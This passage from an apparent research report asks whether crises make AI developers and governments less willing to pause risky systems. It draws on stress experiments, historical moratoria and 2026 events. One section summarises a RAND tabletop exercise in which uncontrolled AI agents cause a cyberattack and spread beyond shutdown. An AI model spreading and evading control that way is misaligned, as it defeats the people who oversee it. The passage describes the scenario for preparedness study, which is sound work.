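Time pressure also has mixed effects in experiments with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which each person starts with facts that favor the wrong option but the group's combined facts favor the right one. In *Group interaction and group decision-making*, members of three-person groups received different information about two drugs. Time pressure led to worse decisions, but only at one of the two strengths of initial agreement tested. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) set out to explain an earlier experiment by Kelly and Karau in which hurried groups unexpectedly did better than groups with plenty of time. In the drug experiment, groups shared more of the facts that only one member held, and chose better, when labels showed members which facts the others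 lacked. A lone tester with evidence of danger holds such a fact, and labeling it is much easier than removing the time pressure.

When control does tighten, the decision may not get worse. *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* (Post, De Smet and colleagues, 2022) reports randomized experiments with 72 teams that managed simulated crises. Teams with directive leaders decided faster and more accurately when they knew the type of crisis. In unfamiliar crises, teams were more accurate if their leaders invited contributions. Every team faced a crisis, so the results do not show how a crisis itself changes decisions, but they suggest that tight control suits a routine fault better than evidence of a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before.

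### Individuals under stress

A crisis could also affect decision-makers individually, by making them more willing to take risks or less concerned about the future. A 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand of laboratory studies on stress and decisions under uncertainty found that, on average, stressed people took slightly more risk and pursued rewards slightly more (d = 0.17), but the results were inconsistent across studies.

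Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, list 16 similar earlier experiments. Five found no significant effect. The rest found more risk taking, more caution or a mixture, often in only some of the subjects. The results may differ partly because researchers usually count safe choices, and careless choices can distort the count. Suppose two people have the same preferences, but one sometimes clicks on the wrong option. If most of those mistakes land on the safe option, that person will look more cautious.

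Parslow and Rose gave 194 people a simple task in which careless choices were easy to spot. Half first went through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of others, a standard way to cause stress. Everyone then made 20 choices between two coin-toss gambles, one safer than the other. The risky gamble improved from one choice to the next, so a person who had switched to it had no good reason to switch back. The unstressed group made 12.67 safe choices on average and the stressed group 13.16, a difference that chance could easily produce. Stress did not make people switch back more often either.

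The experiment was larger than most, but it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17. It is evidence against a large increase in risk taking, particularly because the small difference it found was toward caution.

Studies of patience point the same way. Researchers ask people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and often describe the answers with the formula

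V = A / (1 + kD)

where *A* is the later reward, *D* is the delay, *V* is what the reward is worth to the person today and *k* measures impatience. Someone who is indifferent between €20 now and €40 in a month has k = 1 per month. If stress raised k to 3, the €40 would be worth only €10 today, and the person would take the €20. An executive who changed in this way would give more weight to this month's release and less to harm that might come next year.

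*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 effects from 11 studies and found no reliable change in how impatient people were for money. The average standardized difference, a measure similar to *d*, was −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. A 2014 meta-analysis had found more impatience under stress, with a moderate-to-large effect. But it included many studies that only asked people how stressful their lives were, and people with stressful lives may be impatient for other reasons, such as a shortage of money. Forbes and colleagues included only experiments that caused stress and compared stressed participants with a control group.

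These studies weaken the idea that stress by itself makes careful executives take more risks. But their conditions differ from a crisis in important ways. People managing a crisis make decisions while it is still happening, whereas Forbes and colleagues left out studies in which people chose during the stressful event, and Parslow and Rose started the gambles 35 minutes after the stress began. The subjects were also playing for modest sums of their own, and they already knew all their options, so stress could not make them overlook one.

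### Officials in simulated AI emergencies

Exercises for policymakers have more realistic subjects and stories than these experiments, but much weaker comparisons. The research organization RAND runs a series of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in the series. Players acted as senior US national security officials and advised the president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

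The players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and the responses they wanted were incompatible. This matters for a pause because an attack can look like an outside emergency at first and like an incident caused by an AI system a week later. Defenders in an outside emergency want all the AI they can get, so a government could expand its use of a model before finding out that the model had caused the attack.

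The players wanted to stop the rogue agents and asked for a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems. They said that the United States had no such plan and had not built the means to carry one out. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Their wish to shut down the agents is weak evidence of whether they would pause a risky system, because the agents were already attacking the country and shutting them down meant giving up no benefits. Stopping a profitable model because of a worrying test is a much harder decision.

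A rival's advance seems to have had a different effect. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players who saw an advantage in moving first favored a more aggressive response that would bypass the normal process. That fits the expectation that a race makes restraint harder. But the players split into camps based on their beliefs, so those who already favored aggressive policies may have been quicker to see an advantage in moving first.

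Other exercises have involved different players and emergencies. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior German, Dutch and French officials play cabinet members in an AI crisis. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise in 2025 in which Canadian officials worked through several AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects facilitators' lessons from 43 games in which players acted for governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI.

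The organizers designed these exercises to help people prepare, and did not randomly assign groups to a crisis or a calm version of the same story. RAND's scenarios all contain an acute crisis, so they cannot show how often players would stop in calm conditions. RAND's players also discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared. If the list includes a shutdown, the exercise cannot show whether players would have thought of it themselves. If the list doesn't include one, players may not raise it because the designers left it out.

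### What a small team cannot show

A three-person team in a laboratory experiment has no board, no investors and no middle managers who shorten reports before passing them up. Its members usually met on the day of the experiment and have not spent years launching products together, so they have no well-practised response to fall back on. The claim that a threatened AI company will keep building out of habit therefore remains untested in the laboratory.

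Group size could reverse the result about leaders. Driskell and Salas point out that a leader with one subordinate has only one source of advice, while the head of a large organization has many and may rely on a few trusted people under stress. Stress might therefore make leaders listen more in small teams but centralize decisions in large organizations. All the groups in the tear-gas experiment were the same size, so this explanation is a conjecture.

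Kamphuis draws a more pessimistic lesson for organizations that spread information and authority widely. If threat makes them centralize, the person who takes over may not know enough to decide, because the organization never built channels for passing information to the top. It could end up worse off than an organization that had always been hierarchical. Many AI companies probably share some of these features, but Kamphuis was extrapolating from three-person teams to military command, and applying the lesson to a company with thousands of employees is at least as large an extrapolation.

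The threats also differ, since tear gas can physically harm the person deciding, while a rival's new model threatens an executive's company, reputation and wealth, perhaps for months. People may cope with these threats differently, and an executive can go home, sleep and call a lawyer before deciding.

### A direct test

An experiment could test the claim by giving every team the same AI warning and varying only the situation around it. Teams of five would play the leaders of an AI company. Each player would have an inbox, as in the evacuation experiment, and the head of testing would receive a report that a new model may be able to break into computer networks. The company's policy would require a pause in this case. The experimenters would randomly assign each team to an ordinary week, a war in which hospitals are under cyberattack, or a rival's surprise release of a much better model.

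The report must have the same wording and arrive at the same minute in every condition. The calm teams also need as many messages and as tight a deadline as the others. Otherwise, any difference between the teams could be due to workload or time pressure instead of the crisis. In half of the wartime sessions, the suspect model would help protect the hospitals, and in the other half it would have no role in the emergency. If teams kept the model running only when it was helping, the risk to the hospitals from stopping it would be enough to explain their decision. If they also kept it running when it had no role, the crisis would be affecting their judgment in some other way.

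Some teams in each condition should receive a reassuring report instead of the alarming one. If a crisis makes teams pause less often, this comparison would help show whether they have become reluctant to pause or have stopped paying attention to the report. Only teams that were still paying attention would pause more often after the alarming report than after the reassuring one.

The researchers would record whether anybody opened the report, whether anybody proposed a pause, and whether the team stopped training, held back the release or withdrew a model already in use. After the decision, they would ask each player privately how likely harm had seemed and how much the team would have lost by pausing. They would have to wait until then because asking about a pause earlier would suggest the idea to the players. The answers and the record of the discussion would help distinguish the perception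 route from the neglect route.

Researchers would need many more teams than past experiments used. If half of the calm teams paused and only a quarter of the crisis teams did, they would need about 58 teams in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 13 teams in each, as in the oxygen experiment, the chance would be only about one in four. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, an 80% chance would require nearly 400 teams per condition. Experiments this large would be expensive but not unrealistic, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has already run hundreds of simulations, and the format Smith and colleagues describe requires no preparation from the players.

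An incident caused by the model itself has no calm version, so experimenters could tell one team that the model had broken into a hospital's network and another that it had broken into a laboratory copy of that network. Both teams would have almost the same technical evidence about what the model can do, but only the first would have a real victim to deal with.

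## Historical decisions to stop or continue during a crisis

Historical decision-makers had patients, armies or careers at stake, while players in an experiment lose very little if they choose badly. However, researchers running an experiment can give every team the same warning and vary only the crisis. Each historical decision happened only once, so nobody can observe what the same people would have done with the same warning in a calm year. The most useful cases are those in which someone knew an activity was hazardous, could have stopped it and had to decide during an emergency.

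### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The radioactive fallout frightened people around the world. Burr and Montford cite a later US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 people.

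The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear testing in March 1958. In August, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The offer specified what would end the pause, but nothing obliged the United States to extend it after the year ended.

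The Soviet Union broke that condition in the first week. The talks opened on 31 October, and on 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that Soviet tests were continuing. The United States still kept to its halt. At the end of 1959, with no treaty in sight, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, let the formal promise lapse and declared the country "free to resume", but promised to announce any tests in advance. None of the three countries tested for another twenty months. The pause lasted through a crisis in May 1960, when the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane wrecked a summit at which the leaders might have agreed on a ban.

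The moratorium on nuclear testing ended during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted a German peace treaty that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in West Berlin. President Kennedy refused, both sides built up their forces, and in August East Germany closed the border inside the city. On 30 August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later.

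Khrushchev had decided in July to hold new nuclear tests. The American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes a Kremlin meeting where he announced the decision to the weapons scientists. Only Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected openly. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. According to sakharov.space, Khrushchev replied, "Sakharov, don't try to tell us what to do or how to behave." Sakharov then helped to prepare the tests, including a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. He had earlier estimated that each megaton from even a "clean" bomb would kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. At that rate, the 50-megaton test alone would kill about 330,000. The estimate assumes that harm is proportional to radiation dose even when the dose is tiny,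 which scientists still dispute.

Khrushchev blamed the crisis for the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. In the Soviet *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (Vinogradov, 1961), he tells the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that it was "a decision made under duress". According to the next day's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he said he shared Nehru's fears about contamination, but that "we do not need a clean atmosphere" if the West was mobilizing to attack. This is a nearly pure example of a crisis making a pause seem more harmful, because he admitted the hazard of testing and argued that stopping would be worse.

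There are reasons to doubt Khrushchev. He was speaking to Nehru, the leader of a neutral country whose support he wanted, and at least one of his assurances, that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, was false. He also gave reasons that had little to do with Berlin: France was still testing, the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the West, and the inspections the Americans wanted looked to him like espionage. The White House (1961) called Berlin a "pretext", but it was not neutral either.

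Secret American assessments are more helpful because they were meant to predict Soviet behavior rather than win an argument. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) linked the announcement to Khrushchev's fading hopes of Western concessions on Berlin. The State Department's intelligence estimate, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), cited military needs as a growing motive, above all developing missile defenses. The analysts judged that Western firmness over Berlin had "almost certainly" played a major role too. But they also thought that the Soviets had been preparing the test site for many months, and had for a while expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. If this is right, the Berlin crisis mainly determined when the Soviet Union resumed tests that its military already wanted.

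The same analysts thought new tests were very unlikely to produce usable weapons within the next few months. Testing could therefore intimidate the West over Berlin but could hardly help the Soviet Union fight there, so holding off for a few more months would have harmed the Soviet Union less than Khrushchev claimed.

Kennedy faced the same crisis but resumed testing only after the Soviet Union had. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, had pressed for new tests since the start of 1961, and he had resisted. The day after the Soviet announcement, the White House (1961) expressed complete confidence in the size of the American stockpile in a second statement. On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan (1961) offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing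 a Three-Power Agreement*. Two days later, after the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy (1961) ordered underground tests "with no fallout" in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*. He did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

Kennedy did not resume nuclear testing in July or August, so the emergency alone had not made restraint impossible. He resumed only after the Soviet Union did, and he began with the type of test that threatened the public least. The Soviet decision therefore seems to have mattered more to the American side than the danger of war.

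### A research pause with an exception written in

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, usually so that scientists can learn how it might evolve. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents with dangerous agents, including anthrax. On 17 October, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them.

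The accidents had not involved gain-of-function experiments, as noted in *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft report by NSABB, a US biosecurity advisory board. Officials responded to a scare by stopping a related activity that hadn't caused it, which is good evidence that frightening events can produce restraint. It helped that officials already knew what they might stop. Scientists had been arguing about these experiments since two groups made bird flu transmissible between mammals, and flu researchers had voluntarily suspended some of the work in 2012. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the moratorium "long over-due" in a KCUR story (2014).

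The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research began during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of questions and answers from the US health department, says that the two were unrelated. The pause covered other viruses, so it didn't hinder the Ebola response. Officials can evidently pause an activity during an outside emergency if the emergency response doesn't depend on that activity.

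MERS was a harder case because the virus had infected hundreds of people in the Middle East and killed many of them. The pause halted experiments to adapt the virus to mice, which would have let scientists test drugs and vaccines. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) let the head of a funding agency exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". HHS had put this exception in a footnote to the original policy statement.

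Within two months of the moratorium's start, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that NIH had not yet refused any exemption request. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the moratorium had paused 21 projects and that 10 of them eventually got funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

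The pause looks weak because officials granted exemptions in almost half of cases, and those officials ran the agencies that had chosen to fund the work. But the exempted MERS studies may never have belonged under the pause. The researchers argued that their changes would make the virus worse for mice and probably not for people. That convinced Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the earlier flu experiments, who told the US broadcaster NPR that ending the moratorium on coronavirus work seemed "reasonable and prudent". He argued that the risk was low, whereas the written exception was for urgent need. A more precise definition of the dangerous experiments might have made those exemptions unnecessary.

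Meanwhile, the most disputed work stayed stopped. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, received stop-work orders and did not ask for a waiver. HHS's *Research Reviews* describes two projects whose funders redirected the money to other research. Officials expected the pause to last 12 months, but it lasted 38. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause, and a new system for reviewing risky proposals replaced it. COVID-19 appeared two years later, so nobody found out how many exemptions officials would have granted during a pandemic.

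### Stops in the middle of a crisis

On 13 April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Out of about 6.8 million doses given, doctors had reported six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot, all in women, one of whom had died. COVID-19 was still killing several hundred Americans a day, and the vaccine was one of the main defenses against it. States stopped using it almost at once, although the pause was only a recommendation.

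The pause lasted ten days. Outside advisers to the agencies met on the second day and declined to vote because they wanted more data. By their next meeting, on 23 April, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume, with one abstention. The vaccine returned with a warning about clots. Polls suggested that trust in it had fallen, though researchers disagree about whether the pause reduced vaccination overall.

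The United States could make this pause without running short of vaccine because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines made up more than 95% of the doses that Americans had received. But countries with fewer alternatives also stopped. In March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over similar clots, while infections were rising and vaccines were scarce. They resumed within about ten days, after the European Medicines Agency judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Britain had similar evidence and kept using the vaccine. Since these countries faced the same warning during the same pandemic, the crisis alone can't explain why some stopped and others didn't.

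The trading halts of March 2020, by contrast, were automatic. US stock exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. Under the 2020 rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close would stop all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall would stop it again, and a 20% fall would close the market for the day. As investors realized the scale of the pandemic, the index reached the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped each time.

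These halts are evidence that a stopping rule can stay in force during a panic, but weak evidence that stopping helped. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A longer halt would have required a decision, and it did not happen. Steven Mnuchin, the US treasury secretary, said on 17 March that the government wanted to keep the markets open, though perhaps for shorter hours.

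Automatic rules can also fail. At the start of 2016 China introduced one that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, so the rule may have made the falls worse.

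### An override without an emergency

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber seals in the boosters had let hot gas escape on an earlier cold flight, and the engineers did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. The overnight forecast was well below freezing.

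Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle's boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company then reversed its advice not to launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

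NASA already had a formal rule that could have stopped the flight. In the summer of 1985, after finding damaged seals, it had imposed a *launch constraint*, which barred further flights unless an official resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch knew about neither the waivers nor the argument the night before.

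When NASA launched Challenger in January 1986, it was under pressure from its schedule but faced no war or sudden threat to its survival. It had planned 15 flights for 1986, after nine the year before, and bad weather and technical trouble had already delayed this mission several times. Everybody had seen the schedule pressure coming for months. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later put more weight on habit, arguing that NASA had seen minor seal damage on so many successful flights that the damage had come to look normal.

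The decision to launch *Challenger* involved lost detail, pressure on objectors and a decision-maker who knew the system second-hand. Threat-rigidity theory predicts all three under acute threat, but here they happened under an ordinary deadline, which makes it harder to explain overrides by crisis. If ordinary deadlines already cause many overrides, a crisis may add less than the theory suggests.

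### What the successful stops shared

The vaccine pause and the trading halts were both short, and people or rules with a narrow job imposed them. Either feature may explain why they succeeded, as may a preset trigger or the availability of substitutes. The other cases allow a rough check of each explanation.

| Case | Preset rule for stopping | Expected length | Who could keep the activity going | Substitute | Result |
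|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | None | Open-ended from 1960 | Each country's leader | Laboratory work; for atmospheric tests, underground ones | Ended after almost three years |
| Gain-of-function pause | None | 12 months | Head of the funding agency | Other research on the same viruses | 10 of 21 projects exempted |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | None | Days | Health agencies and states | Two other vaccines | Stopped for ten days |
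| Trading halts | 7% fall in share prices | 15 minutes | Nobody on the day | Trading later the same day | Stopped four times |
| *Challenger* | Launch constraint | Until warmer weather | NASA's booster manager | A later launch | Launched |

A preset trigger was neither necessary nor enough to make decision-makers stop. The health agencies used their judgment to stop, without having committed to a threshold number of blood clots. NASA had a rule but waived it. The US trading halts were different because no one could waive them in the minutes available. China's rule could not be waived within the day either, but the regulator could still abolish it overnight.

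Shorter stops are less disruptive, and the table fits that to some extent. Yet NASA launched *Challenger* even though waiting for warmer weather would probably have delayed it by only a day or so. Mulloy's remark about April suggests he worried that if NASA accepted 53°F as the lower limit for one launch, it might have to accept it for every winter launch. A developer considering a two-week pause could also worry about setting a precedent. The pause that collapsed was also not the long one on gain-of-function research, which ran for three years, though with many exceptions.

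What else a decision-maker is responsible for seems to matter more than how narrow their authority is. Mulloy had narrow authority over the launch constraint, and Khrushchev could end the Soviet moratorium more or less alone, yet both went ahead. Mulloy was also responsible for delivering a launch, whereas the vaccine regulators' job was to judge safety, and a slower vaccination campaign was not mainly their failure. The heads of research agencies had mixed responsibilities, since they had to protect the public from accidents but also wanted treatments for MERS.

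Of the four factors, having a substitute has the best support. Americans could take another vaccine when one was paused, and Kennedy could test nuclear weapons underground, which helped him delay atmospheric tests for almost eight months. But four large European countries suspended a vaccine they could not easily replace, so a substitute makes stopping easier but is not essential.

The most important difference may be whether a rival could gain from the pause, which none of these features captures. When the United States stopped testing bombs, the Soviet Union could gain from it. The coronavirus could not deliberately exploit a ten-day vaccine pause, and a trading halt stops every investor at once. Only the test moratorium required rivals who feared each other to hold back together, and it is the case in which restraint ended completely. An AI developer that fears a rival has more in common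 with Khrushchev or Kennedy than with a vaccine regulator, so the successful stops are weaker precedents than they first appear. They are better precedents for withdrawing a product when other products can do the same work.

### The case that crises make restraint possible

Those who hold the opposing view note that calm conditions haven't produced much restraint either. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible now. The United States sees no reason to limit its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models. Better summits won't change this, but a severe AI crisis might, because it would make the danger of doing nothing impossible to ignore.

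Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to shorten the time for decisions, weaken the people who would normally veto an agreement, and concentrate authority in fewer people. Threat-rigidity theory also predicts this concentration, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it can help, because a few leaders can agree quickly on something that dozens of agencies and companies would otherwise block.

In this argument, crises can lead to good rules but don't guarantee them. Lasting results are expected when people see clearly what went wrong, the harm falls on all the major powers, experts have recognized authority, and suitable institutions already exist. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions. Banks failed in every major economy at once, central banks and finance ministries could act, and governments later agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold. Some of the new rules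 had preset thresholds. A bank whose importance score is high enough automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, spread to more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no international body had the authority to make them. COVID-19 was a large enough crisis to force cooperation, but it mostly didn't. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from, the public lost trust in experts, and countries competed for vaccines. Including such a large failure makes the paper's conditions more credible than a list of successes would.

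The argument is particularly relevant to pauses because a company may be willing to stop only if its competitors stop too, and nobody can organize that in calm times. If a crisis let governments make every company stop, companies would lose their main reason to continue. The AI incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether warning shots have this effect.

However, Wilkinson and colleagues' evidence is mostly about what happened after the crisis, and they describe the aim as coordination "in the aftermath" of a crisis. During the financial crisis, central banks lent huge sums and governments guaranteed and bailed out banks. They kept a dangerous system running because its collapse would have been worse, which is another example of the cost route. The main US reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, became law in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The one real stop during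 the crisis came in September 2008, when the US markets regulator banned investors from betting against the shares of about 800 financial companies for less than three weeks.

WannaCry offers better evidence about behavior during a crisis. Chatham House reports that some hospital organizations shut down their own computers as a precaution because they "had not received central advice early enough". Without orders from the top, local managers accepted immediate harm to patient care. COVID-19 offers far more evidence. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks, accepting a level of harm that almost nobody would have thought politically possible in January. These lockdowns are evidence against the view that people in a crisis can't bring themselves to stop things.

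The decision may have depended on whether the activity appeared to be making the crisis worse or helping people get through it. Schools spread the virus, infected computers spread WannaCry, and regulators believed that bets against banks were driving down the banks' shares, so stopping these activities was part of the response. Nuclear tests, and drug research on a virus that was already killing people, looked like ways of getting through a crisis, and the pressure was to continue them. The vaccine pauses are an exception, since regulators stopped something that was helping. The other cases suggest that a developer is more likely to stop an AI system that has caused the emergency than one that might help to end it.

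### Restraint during a crisis and after it

Both views can be true, because they are often about different moments in the same story.

| Crisis | While it lasted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | US atmospheric nuclear tests continued | Treaty banning atmospheric tests, about nine months later |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 1986 | Two neighboring reactors ran for about another day | International conventions on nuclear accidents, within months |
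| Financial crisis, 2008 | Governments rescued banks; short ban on bets against bank shares | Stricter banking rules, about two years later |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Some hospital organizations shut down their computers | New British procedures; few international rules |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Lockdowns; vaccine pauses | International agreement with many weak or non-binding terms |

The Cuban missile crisis shows the contrast between decisions made during and after a crisis most clearly, because the same leaders dealt with the same hazard in both periods. The American nuclear test series that began in April 1962 continued through October, when the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war, and ended on 3 November. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev and Kennedy wrote to each other about renewing work on arms control. In August 1963 the two countries signed a treaty with Britain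 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The Cuban Missile Crisis was only one cause of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Burr and Montford find that the crisis increased both sides' interest in a treaty, but that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring 1963, and that secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June helped to change his mind. The negotiators also had a draft the United States and Britain had written in August 1962, two months before the crisis. This supports Chatham House's advice to prepare agreements in advance. The treaty was only a partial stop because it left underground testing legal, and Burr and Montford note that such tests then became routine.

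Khrushchev's decision in 1961 suggests why a crisis can end an existing moratorium but help to create a new treaty. A moratorium already in force lasts as long as the people who want to break it can be blocked. A crisis that weakens vetoes therefore weakens Sakharov's, in so far as he had one. A new treaty needs the agreement of nearly all the officials who could block it, so weaker vetoes make it easier to reach. Wilkinson and colleagues are writing about new agreements, while the hypothesis about pausing concerns promises that people have already made. The same concentration of power could lead an AI company to break its pause commitment in the first week of a war and help governments to negotiate a common one a year later.

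Restraint adopted after a crisis can prevent the next accident but not the one that prompted it. If an AI system could do irreversible harm during the crisis, a good treaty the following year would be too late. Restraint can also take years to arrive. In May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace the rules on risky biological research, and NIH began to terminate or suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

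A broken pause can make later ones harder to agree on. In January 1963, President Kennedy postponed some underground nuclear tests while talks continued, but said he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). He was still willing to pause for a limited time if the United States stayed ready to resume testing.

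### How far chosen cases can go

These cases are all famous because something dramatic happened. A wartime committee that quietly stopped a project after a worrying report would probably not appear in history books, nor would one that ignored the report and caused no harm. Chatham House chose its three main cases to differ in scale and type of response, which is a sensible way to learn how crises can change rules but can't show how often they do.

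The choice of cases also affects the conclusion about what works. When five main cases differ in at least five ways, it is easy to find a feature that separates the successes from the failures, and another writer could choose five other cases and find a different feature. The AstraZeneca suspensions and China's trading halts each weakened an explanation that had looked convincing from the American examples alone.

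Two of the cases have complete counts. The S&P 500 fell by 7% four times in March 2020, and trading stopped each time. The gain-of-function pause covered 21 projects, 10 of which received exemptions. Neither count includes a calm period for comparison. A proper test would require a list of every serious safety warning in one field over several decades, to compare the share that led to a stop in crisis years with the share in ordinary years. Drug regulators may be the best source, since they keep records of safety reports even when they decide not to act.

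## What AI developers and governments did in 2026

AI has no comparable public record, only a few episodes in which someone stopped a powerful system or came under pressure to stop one. Five episodes from 2026 bear directly on the hypothesis, and the best documented of these began just before a war.

### A stop order with an exception for the military

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US Central Command used Claude during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Olson cites in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). McNamee, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that the model ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software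 that analyzes classified data and ranks targets.

The directive to stop using Anthropic's products was already in force when the strikes began hours later, but it had an exception that let the military keep using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the directive in full. Most agencies had to stop immediately, while "Agencies like the Department of War" (the Pentagon), which already used Anthropic's products, had six months to phase them out. A little over an hour after the directive was issued, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that Anthropic would continue to supply his department for up to six months.

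The order came out of a contract dispute, not a warning about Claude. The Pentagon had demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to permit two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Safety was one reason for the refusal. Dario Amodei had told officials that, judging by its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. But Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supported every other lawful national security use. After the war started, Amodei promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as the transition took, so that troops would not lose important tools during combat. Both the government and Anthropic wanted Claude to keep running during the war, even though they were about to fight each other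 in court.

The order allows an unusually clean comparison between agencies, because many received the same instruction about the same model on the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The military, which had built Claude into its operations, took about seven months to comply.

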